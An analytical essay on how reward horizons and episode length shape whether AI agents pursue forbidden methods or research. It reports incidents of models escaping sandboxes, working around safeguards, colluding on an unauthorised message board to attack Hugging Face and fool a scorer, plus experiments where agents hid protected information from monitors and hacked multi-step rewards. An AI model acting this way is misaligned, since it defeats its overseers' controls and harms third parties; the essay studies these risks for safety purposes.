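In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After a long stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails. Shen and colleagues tested 103 scenarios with short and long histories, and with and without a reminder of the rule. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely 12.4% of the time when the history was long and there was no reminder, and 1.0% of the time in each of the other three conditions. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model,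 reached 31.1% with a long history and no reminder.

The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 56 to 160 turns. A research agent that reads code and test results for several hours would normally accumulate far more text. The experiment does not show how quickly the problem would grow at that length.

In long conversations, models may stop following prohibitions sooner than other instructions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a software-debugging job with three things they had to do in every response and five they must never do, and measured their compliance as the conversation went on, in 4,416 trials. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it continued to include a required incident number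 every time. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this pattern, which a developer checking only for the required text would have missed. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules.

Gamage found that failures rose with the amount of text in the context, while the number of turns had no clear separate effect. All of his rules concerned formatting or wording, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether bans on more serious actions lose their effect at the same rate.

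Fading therefore depends on how much text the run has accumulated, not directly on the reward horizon. Ending the run early helps, and so does repeating the rule. Shen and colleagues built a system that stores safety rules and reminds the agent of the relevant ones when a task resumes. This reduced Qwen3.5-4B's unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%, and adding an automatic check of each action before it ran lowered the rate to 1.9%. With the full system, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in their tests.

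### OpenAI's long-running model

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI describes both persistence and forgotten instructions in a general-purpose model that it designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI, the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a limit in their working environment. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

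In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal messaging service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to publish on a public site. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

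The detour's lead time of about an hour would fit easily into a one-day episode. It is unclear whether publishing could have raised the model's score, and because its two instructions conflicted, the model may have regarded publishing as part of the job. All 12 models in Unfinished-Bench broke rules more often when the rules appeared in documents than when the user stated them, whereas this model followed a document over its user's instruction. But in both cases, the violation let the agent complete more of the work.

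In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem for which other systems had already submitted successful but private solutions. The model tried to recover those solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, it worked around the safeguard and openly wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing so. OpenAI does not report whether the model obtained the solutions. It could have used any it obtained immediately, so a short reward horizon would have done little to discourage the attempt.

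OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs. It paused internal access to the new model and trained it to retain instructions better, which it says kept the model aligned for longer. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, since a series of steps can break a rule even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

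To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no further serious circumvention.

This is a developer's account of its own model, and it omits the number of runs, their length and how often the model broke a rule. OpenAI also does not disclose the reward horizon used in training. The incidents show that a restriction can hold against one model and fail against a more persistent one, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether a shorter reward horizon would have made a difference.

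### Coherent pursuit or random error

Spending an hour on a single obstacle looks like the consistent pursuit of a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether long runs usually fail in this way or produce errors that follow no pattern. They ran models on the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

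Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though their average accuracy was similar. The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems may be more likely to cause something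 like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

If this holds for research agents, it is somewhat reassuring about forbidden research that takes days to produce results, because an agent would have to stick to a plan for that long. It is less reassuring about shortcuts, because opening a forbidden file takes only one action, and an agent that tries things at random can still get past a restriction if it tries often enough.

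The result may also not carry over to cases where breaking a rule raises the score. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful reward misspecification, so the score rewarded what the designers wanted. They worry that when the reward is misspecified, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. If an agent scores higher by opening a forbidden dataset, its reward is misspecified, and training would push it towards the same violation every time.

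### The missing evidence on forbidden subjects

The rule-breaking in these experiments and in OpenAI's account mainly involves forbidden methods, such as altering records, skipping approvals or getting around a sandbox. None of the studies cited here both varies episode length and measures whether agents research a forbidden subject.

| Study | What the researchers varied or compared | What the rules covered |
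| --- | --- | --- |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Level and kind of pressure; name of the forbidden tool | Use of a harmful tool |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the prompt demanded the target or only described it | Ethical, legal and safety limits on how to reach it |
| Lee and colleagues | Push to finish; where the rule appeared | Approvals, protected data and other people's work |
| Shen and colleagues | Length of history; whether the user repeated the rule | Safety steps, such as approval before deleting email |
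| Gamage | Length of conversation; amount of added text | Formatting and wording |
| Hägele and colleagues | Length of reasoning and number of actions; model size | No rule against a higher-scoring method |

PropensityBench comes closest to testing restricted research, because two of its four domains are biological and chemical security, and its forbidden tools stand in for dangerous work in those fields. But the agent only has to call a simulated tool once to finish its task. It does not have to choose a forbidden topic, spend days learning about it and then apply what it has learned, so the experiment cannot show whether a long lead time would deter it.

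The studies also test finished models. A longer test gives the agent more time and more text to keep track of, but it doesn't change the reward horizon used to train the model. A direct experiment would train copies of one model with different reward horizons, then give them all the same tasks, running time and access to a forbidden subject with a known lead time. If the copies trained with short horizons took up the subject less often, that would support the argument for limiting the horizon. If all the copies took it up equally often, that would suggest the reward horizon doesn't determine whether agents pursue it, at least in that setting.

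## How incentives and goals reach past the end of an episode

An agent may try to influence what happens after its episode because training rewards those later effects, so the reward horizon is longer than the developer thinks. It may also have learned a goal that involves later effects, even if those effects never changed its score. A developer who finds an unintended reward can remove it by changing which results are used to score each action, but this would not remove a goal the agent already has.

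### Testing whether an algorithm ignores the future

Carlsmith describes a simple test of the reward horizon in which an agent can each day either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers treat each day as one episode. An agent that always takes earns 1 a day, and one that always gives earns 10 a day from the second day on. If the reward horizon is one day, training should teach the agent to take. If the agent learns to give, the horizon is longer than the designers intended.

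Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran this kind of test with smaller numbers in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They modelled it on the prisoner's dilemma, with the agent playing against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
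| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in both rows, but an agent that always defects earns −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so an agent was supposed to ignore the next reward and defect, and it failed the test if it mostly cooperated.

Agents trained with REINFORCE almost always learned to defect. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method, which means it makes an action more or less likely according to the reward that follows it. In this test, the agent cannot see its previous action, and it picks each new one at random with a probability that training adjusts. If it cooperated last time, its reward now is 1 higher whichever action it picks, so on average the bonus does not make either action more likely. The extra 1/2 for defecting makes defection more likely. Carlsmith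 considers the objection that training should reinforce cooperation because it earns more overall, and concludes, after talking to people who know more about reinforcement learning, that the objection is wrong for at least some algorithms.

Population-based training gave a different result. This method trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Krueger and colleagues still trained each learner using REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, and scored the learners by their reward at the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up cooperating. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and short intervals give the method more chances to copy them.

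The researchers suggest two reasons why learners cooperate. When the interval between selections is several steps, a learner's cooperation has time to raise its own later score, which selection then rewards. This doesn't explain why cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. For that case, they point to a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it is already benefiting when selection compares the scores. In their worked example, one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting, scores 1/2 and gets copied. One step later, its score falls to −1/2, the lowest in the group, and selection overwrites it.

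To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues tested each property alone, in a separate algorithm. When they replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. This setup had no population or selection, and the discount factor was again 0.

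Ten of 30 Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent in a cooperative phase has usually just cooperated, so its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from the bottom row of the table, where the reward is 0. If its estimate for defecting rises above that, it defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 each time after the first, and the estimate falls again. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. Cooperation lasted for 50,000 steps in longer runs, but it depended on the researchers starting the agent with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect.

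Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the algorithm learns as though it did not. Their results show that a developer can reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training method, even if the reward stays the same, and that setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee a short reward horizon. The agents were tiny, with a single adjustable number in the REINFORCE version, so the experiment cannot show how often changing the training method reveals hidden incentives in language models.

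### How one run can affect another

Research agents that share a folder or a long-term memory can affect one another's scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that writing useful notes lowers a run's score by 1 point and raises the next run's score by 10. If training updates the policy on each run's own score, it discourages writing notes, because a run that writes them scores 1 point less than an otherwise identical run. But it encourages reading notes, because that raises the score of the run that reads them.

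This matters for restricted research because an agent can take seconds to reuse findings from a shared folder that took another agent ten days to obtain. Training can therefore reward agents for using restricted work even if it never rewards any agent for starting it. The first agent might have done the work by accident or for some goal of its own.

Selection among training runs can also reward the agent that writes the notes. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, each with its own folder, and keeps the version with the best average score. A version that always leaves notes scores about 9 points more per run than one that never does, so the developer is likely to keep it, even though the updates within each run discouraged the habit. Carlsmith warns that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from ordinary updates. The developer chooses once among 20 versions, while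 training may update each version thousands of times. Krueger and colleagues selected repeatedly among populations of up to 1,000 learners, which would be very expensive with large language models.

An agent's output can also change what it or its successors train on. If it does badly on hard research questions, the developer may give it easier ones. If it writes code or data used to train the next model, it influences that model. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's behavior changes the inputs it later receives. They simulated a news recommender that predicted which articles users would click. A recommender can become more accurate by learning what users like, making their interests easier to predict, or driving away users who are hard to predict. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate faster, and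 users' interests changed faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues tried to break such links with "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma test, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary REINFORCE, although groups of ten learners with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users' interests in the news simulation. The equivalent for research agents would be to give each run a folder written by a different version of the agent, or an empty one. An empty folder also prevents later runs from using forbidden findings, but they lose everything useful in the notes too.

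Sometimes the designers have drawn the boundary of the episode in the wrong place. Language models produce text one token at a time, and Carlsmith notes that their usual training also encourages computation that will help with later tokens. A designer who called each token an episode would be wrong to conclude that the model never prepares for the next one. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. By this definition, actions in many transcripts can belong to one episode if they all contribute to a single score. A single transcript can also contain two episodes, for example if the agent gets one reward for its work and another for checking that work for mistakes.

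### Isolated runs that found each other

Runs can also affect one another while they are in progress. This happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and intended each agent to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

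The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. An error in the test had given the usual participant a task that it could not complete in the intended way. Many of these agents knew this and wanted a general method of getting a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that OpenAI had set up the scorer to check how they obtained their answers, and they hoped that information held by Hugging Face would help them deceive the scorer.

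The attack was a detour, and by pooling their work the agents made it much larger than one agent could have managed. If a piece of forbidden research takes one agent ten days but divides neatly into 100 parts, 100 agents can finish it in under three hours. Few projects divide so neatly, and the investigators note that the agents sometimes got in one another's way. But the investigators also think the agents achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved alone. Cotra, one of the investigators, adds in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that some of the projects lasted longer than any single agent's run.

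A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so many could have joined to improve their own scores. This does not explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Some agents also looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to take part in risky experiments. Such an agent had little to lose by joining, but doing so could not improve its own score. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought the group's research would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers.

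It is unclear how the models acquired this inclination, but training may have rewarded parts of it. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards in training from May. An agent that completed a task with help from such a board would have been rewarded, within a single episode, for using it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviors involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports more specifically that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

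Helping others when it lowers one's own score is harder to explain this way. The agents may have cared about the group's success or imitated the cooperation in the human writing they learned from. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI has not published the reward horizons it used. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts.

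OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the runs in the incident as internal evaluations with reduced safeguards. Each agent had its own task, but the agents worked together on projects that went far beyond those tasks. Whatever the cause, the incident is a warning to developers who rely on short episodes that separate tasks may not keep agents isolated from one another.

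### How a ten-minute reward can produce a goal without a deadline

Even with perfect isolation and a known reward horizon, a model could learn a goal that extends past the horizon. In an example from Carlsmith, a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of maximizing coins within those ten minutes or over all time. If the model has no way during training to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals lead to the same behavior and the same reward, so the reward does not favor either goal.

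Carlsmith thinks a model's goal might lack a deadline because goals do not have one by default. A model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem may learn to want the problem solved, and this goal does not imply that the solution stops mattering after five minutes. Making a model indifferent to everything after a certain time might take extra work, and developers may not know how to do it.

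The model may also measure time in different units than the developer does. The reward horizon is a length of calendar time, but in training the model may have learned only that it has a certain number of steps or tokens. The research agent in the first section's example had 720 steps, which took six hours at 30 seconds each. If it learned to plan for 720 steps and then worked on a project where each step meant waiting a day for a laboratory result, its plans would cover almost two years. Carlsmith thinks this kind of mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely.

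A goal might also lose its time limit later, when the model tries to make sense of its own motives. Training could leave a model with a jumble of habits and preferences that all favour collecting coins, and on reflection it could decide that it really wants as many coins as possible, with no time limit. Carlsmith compares this to people who adopt very long-term goals after studying ethics. He is wary of relying on the comparison, because many people never reflect in this way and many who do still choose short-term goals.

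One of his examples is a scientist AI that develops, during training, the goal of understanding as much about the universe as possible. Such an agent could want to study a forbidden subject even if it had no bearing on the assigned task.

### When training works against such goals

Training works against a long-term goal if pursuing the goal lowers the model's reward. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this improves the odds of a solution. The model would fail the task, and training would make the behavior less likely. Less dramatic cases also lower reward, because effort spent on the distant future is not spent on the score.

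Developers can test for these goals. For example, they could offer the coin-collecting model a choice between 5 coins now and 50 coins after the episode ends. If the model chose the 50, it would score 0 instead of 5, and the training update would weaken whatever led to the choice. Carlsmith sees this as a reason for optimism, but only while the model does not understand that it is in training. A model that does understand could take the 5 coins to avoid being changed, so that it could collect more later. It would then make the same choice as a model that only wants coins within the episode.

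Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a long-term goal because of this kind of pretence. Suppose a model has a short-term curiosity that distracts it from its work and lowers its score. Training could remove the curiosity, or it could extend it into the distant future, which would give the model a reason to score well now in order to survive training and satisfy its curiosity later. Carlsmith doubts that training could easily produce the second change, because training alters a model in tiny steps and each one would have to improve the reward. Making a model slightly more patient may bring no benefit until it is patient enough to start pretending. He compares the change to turning someone who mainly wants to spend time with their family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in their brain. But he does not rule it out, since intuitions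 about what small steps can achieve are often wrong, as they once were about the evolution of the eye.

This part of Carlsmith's analysis is compatible with Shah's argument about training on short tasks, but Carlsmith gives more weight to the possibility that a model's goal could extend past the end of an episode even if training doesn't reward this. Neither has experiments on large models that would settle how likely this is.

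### Do longer episodes make long-term goals more likely?

Companies that want agents to do month-long projects may eventually train them on month-long episodes. Carlsmith points out that the basic argument against expecting training to produce long-term goals applies just as strongly here. A month is still very short compared with a trillion years, and such training would still penalise a model that gave up reward within the month for the sake of distant galaxies.

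He nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make goals that outlast the episode at least somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that to act on the distant future, a model needs a goal, habits of thinking about long-term consequences, and reasonably accurate beliefs about those consequences. Month-long training would develop the habits and beliefs, so a model that then acquired a long-term goal would already have much of what it needed to pursue it. More speculatively, he suggests that such a model might think more often about what happens after the episode, which would give its goals more opportunities to become attached to those events.

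Carlsmith also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He says he is unsure how to justify this. One possible argument is that training favours simpler goals and that a goal without a deadline is simpler. But this would apply to both models, and he does not see why "five minutes" would be meaningfully simpler than "a month".

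Longer episodes also change the incentives of a model with no long-term goal. In a month-long episode, a model whose only goal is a high score at the end has a reason to support any attempt to take control of the scoring, if the attempt would succeed within the month. Carlsmith notes that as episodes get longer, such models behave increasingly like models scheming for power.

Short episodes do not necessarily prevent long-term goals, because developers may try to create such goals on purpose. Waiting a year to see whether an agent's decisions raised a company's profits would make training extremely slow, so a developer could instead reward decisions that look likely to raise next year's profits. If this worked as intended, the agent would care about next year's profits even though its reward never depended on them, which is a beyond-episode goal by Carlsmith's definition. He worries that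 the developer's predictions would guide training less precisely than actual results would. For example, the predictions might not distinguish an agent that wants profits from one that wants profits regardless of the harm to others, so the developer could accidentally give the agent the wrong long-term goal.

### Motives that change during long work

An agent might start a project with short-term motives and acquire longer-term ones along the way. Redwood Research has examined this possibility for what it calls fitness-seekers, AI systems that want to do well in training and evaluation, or to be selected for use. *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds, which differ in how far ahead they look:

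- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants only the current action to be strongly reinforced, so it cares about the discounted rewards that follow that action.
- A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the system that does the work once the developer puts a model into use, and will give up reward now if that helps.

If training gives a single undiscounted reward at the end, it reinforces every action by the same amount, so an agent that cares about the episode behaves identically to one that cares about the action. An agent that seeks influence through deployment may also behave the same way in training. To tell these agents apart, Redwood Research suggests an "honest test", in which the developer truthfully offers the model complete control of its own reward inside a sealed environment. A model that only wants reward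 should accept if it believes the offer, while one that wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting would reveal a reason not to deploy it. Developers who keep removing every model that fails such tests may therefore be left with models whose goals extend further into the future.

A model's beliefs about its episode also matter. If it thinks its whole deployment is one long episode, it may see a reason to carry out plans that would make no sense in a six-hour run, even if it never trained with a reward horizon longer than six hours. If the developer does not train the model on any of its work during deployment, there may be no reward to seek. *Fitness-Seekers* considers it unclear what such a model would do, although it might carry on as if it were still in training.

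Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes several ways an agent could develop a more ambitious goal while it works. It could acquire one by chance, or because its task is so ambitious that it seems to require large effects on the world. An agent that hides a mistake may need to hide more and more to keep the first deception from being discovered. An agent that has always wanted reward may find clear evidence that no more is available and start to reconsider what it wants.

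The new goal could then spread to other agents through memory files, messages, shared code or further training. An agent with a goal far in the future has a reason to recruit others, unlike one that only wants reward for its current action. So a change could have wide effects even if it began in only one run out of many thousands. The essay's one real example of an odd trait spreading between instances is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. But that example involved a persona rather than a plan, and Redwood Research describes its analysis as inherently speculative.

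The Hugging Face incident partly supports this account. Agents with impossible tasks turned to increasingly ambitious projects, and a shared message board drew in hundreds of others. But their stated aim was still to get a passing score, so the incident is not a clear case of short-term motives turning into long-term ones. Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers partly because each instance should be selfish and have little reason to help the others. The incident weakens that argument, because some of the agents on the message board helped others at a risk to their own scores.

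Redwood Research recommends restricting communication that humans cannot read, and checking agents' motives throughout their use rather than only at the start. It also suggests a new kind of safety test, in which people playing the attacker control only a small share of an agent's actions and use them to try to spread a harmful goal. Another option is to give agents smaller tasks. An agent told to advance the frontier of AI has more reason to interfere with its developer's controls than one told to make a specific part of training more efficient on a small budget. Breaking up the work makes agents worse at cooperating towards the overall aim, as bureaucracy does in a large organisation, and deliberate hand-overs between small tasks create new links between them.

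## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Developers who want an agent to prepare for later steps usually let later results count towards its reward, but this also makes a long forbidden detour worthwhile for the agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes a way to get the preparation without the long reward horizon. Training rewards each step for its immediate result and for how promising it looks to an overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, but not for what actually happens afterwards. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their senior author, Shah, also made the argument from the length of training.

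### What a step gets credit for

For an action at step i of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the last step)

MONA maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here r is the reward for a step, γ is the discount factor, and A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Without A, this would be the same as setting γ to 0.

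The agent still works through the whole task. Afterwards, the algorithm cuts the trajectory into single steps, adds the approval to each step's own reward, and updates the policy as if each step were a complete episode. In the earlier example of a six-hour run with 720 steps, the final accuracy score would affect only the last action, and the reward horizon would shrink from six hours to 30 seconds.

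For this to work, the approval must not depend on the action's observed consequences. Within that limit, the overseer can evaluate the action as thoroughly as it likes. It could commission a research project to judge a single action, or open a prediction market in which traders bet on how useful the action will be.

Farquhar and colleagues prove which incentives MONA removes by drawing arrows from each action to the state it produces, from each state to the next, and from each state to its reward. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they stop at the current state, its reward and its approval. The action still affects later states, but training does not respond to those effects. The agent still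 has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking now.

The proof also covers only the training updates. A developer who trained 20 agents with MONA and kept the one that produced the best finished projects would be choosing by the outcomes that MONA removed from the training signal. This kind of selection can bring back a longer horizon, as it did for Krueger and colleagues.

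### Tests, loans and boxes

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent can get undeserved reward only by combining two or more steps. The MONA paper builds three environments where this can happen and compares MONA with ordinary training in each. Both methods use the same rewards and differ only in how far back a later reward can credit earlier steps.

In the programming environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent first writes ten tests for a problem and then writes a program to solve it. Another model rates the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent is then rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes, so it can make the second step easy by writing weak tests.

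Ordinary training taught it to do this within about 500 training steps. Asked to sort a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but MONA agents did better on separate tests of whether the programs worked. (The paper shows these scores as curves and gives no figures for them.)

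The reason MONA agents wrote better tests is not obvious, because ten copies of an easy test would all be correct. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP in June 2025 that he thought the rating model probably favoured thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not try a rating that ignored thoroughness completely. With such a rating, MONA would give the agent no reason to write weak tests or to avoid them, so the result would depend on the model's existing habits.

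The loan environment tests whether an agent will hide information from a monitor. The agent summarises a loan application, and a monitor penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the application after seeing only its own summary. It earns 1 if its decision matches the recorded answer and loses 1 otherwise. By design, the applicant's cash flow predicts the answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. The best possible average reward is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without nationality and 1 with it.

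Agents with ordinary training scored above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, these agents' performance fell sharply. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their performance. They missed out on at most 0.6 of a point per application, which they could have earned only by discriminating.

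The monitor had little to do with either result. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information instead of stating it. Lindner told Filan that MONA might fail here under stronger training. Summaries could differ slightly by nationality by accident, and since MONA rewards correct decisions in the second step, the agent could learn to detect the difference. He expects such accidents to be much rarer when the agent has to convey more than which of two nationalities applies.

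The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode once it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can push in both if it first pushes one in front of the camera. For MONA, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that always behaves as intended.

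They also varied the reward horizon from one step to the full 50, summing only the rewards within it. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from the positions where this took the fewest moves. As in the detour model, the hack became worthwhile once the horizon was long enough to include its payoff. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent behaved well at longer horizons too.

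Adding random errors to the approval made agents with very short horizons fail at the task. A somewhat longer horizon made up for the errors without introducing the hack, and Lindner put the workable range at roughly five to 15 steps. In a separate test, an agent that already blocked the camera every time stopped doing so after MONA training. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training rewards, not only by steering the agent away from discovering the hack.

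A longer horizon can produce a lower score. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to explain why they cannot prove that short-sighted training rules out multi-step hacks. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself, although they think this is much less likely than finding the hack by planning.

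### When approval depends on results

Judging a step by where it leads can let reward hacking back in through the overseer. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a separate copy of the model that was not being trained, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the decision's score as the approval. Although the agent still got credit for only one step, it learned to express nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this swayed the copy towards the rewarded decision.

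Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how much the source of the approval matters. He first calculated final rates of good and bad behaviour from the original team's released data, so the first two rows below confirm the team's report but do not repeat its experiment. He then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

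| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval did not hack, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought back the hack. MONA is also meant to work when nobody can recognise a hack, but Heath's classifiers learned from examples of hacking, which assumes that somebody can.

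Heath did not test approval based on simulated or achieved outcomes, so his results don't show how quickly safety declines as approval depends more on what the agent achieves. The loan experiment is better evidence that it does decline.

### A research agent with a forbidden option

Suppose a research agent works in one-hour steps and can spend the next hour either on a permitted experiment or on reading about a forbidden subject. Neither brings immediate reward. By the end of the project, the experiment would add 4 points to the final score and the reading would add 10. Ordinary training without discounting favours the reading.

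With MONA, training depends on the overseer's ratings of the two options instead of the final score. If the overseer expects the experiment to be worth 3 points and the reading only 1, training favours the experiment, even if the overseer does not know that the reading is forbidden or that it would have helped. But if the agent explains convincingly how the reading would help, the overseer may raise the reading's rating to 6, and training will then favour the forbidden option. To prevent this, the overseer has to recognise that the subject is forbidden and lower the rating for that reason.

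The danger is therefore greatest with an overseer who sees the payoff of a bad plan but not its method, because that overseer will approve it. Filan pointed out that an overseer who does not see the payoff will not reward the plan, and one who sees both the payoff and the method will reject it. In research, the dangerous overseer could be someone who can tell that a line of work is heading for a strong result but not that it depends on forbidden knowledge. Lindner agreed with the description but thinks the two safer cases are more likely.

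Delegation might make the dangerous case more common. Filan gave the example of an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company, and tells it what to achieve. The overseer can correctly predict that the optimiser will succeed without knowing how. A research agent that asks a second agent for the best answer it can find presents the overseer with the same problem. Lindner said that approval of this kind brings the outcome reward forward into the present, and that the team had no general method for designing approval that avoids this.

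Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies their reasoning to restricted research.

| How the overseer judges a step | When a step towards forbidden research gains approval |
| --- | --- |
| Imagines completing the project personally | If the overseer would use the step in the same way |
| Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | If the overseer can see why it would help and does not object |
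| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | If traders expect a high score, even by forbidden means |
| Completes the project personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | If the step leads the overseer to use forbidden work unknowingly |
| Lets the agent complete the project in a simulator and uses the score | If the forbidden work pays off in the simulator |
| Waits for the agent's real result | If the forbidden work pays off, as in ordinary training |

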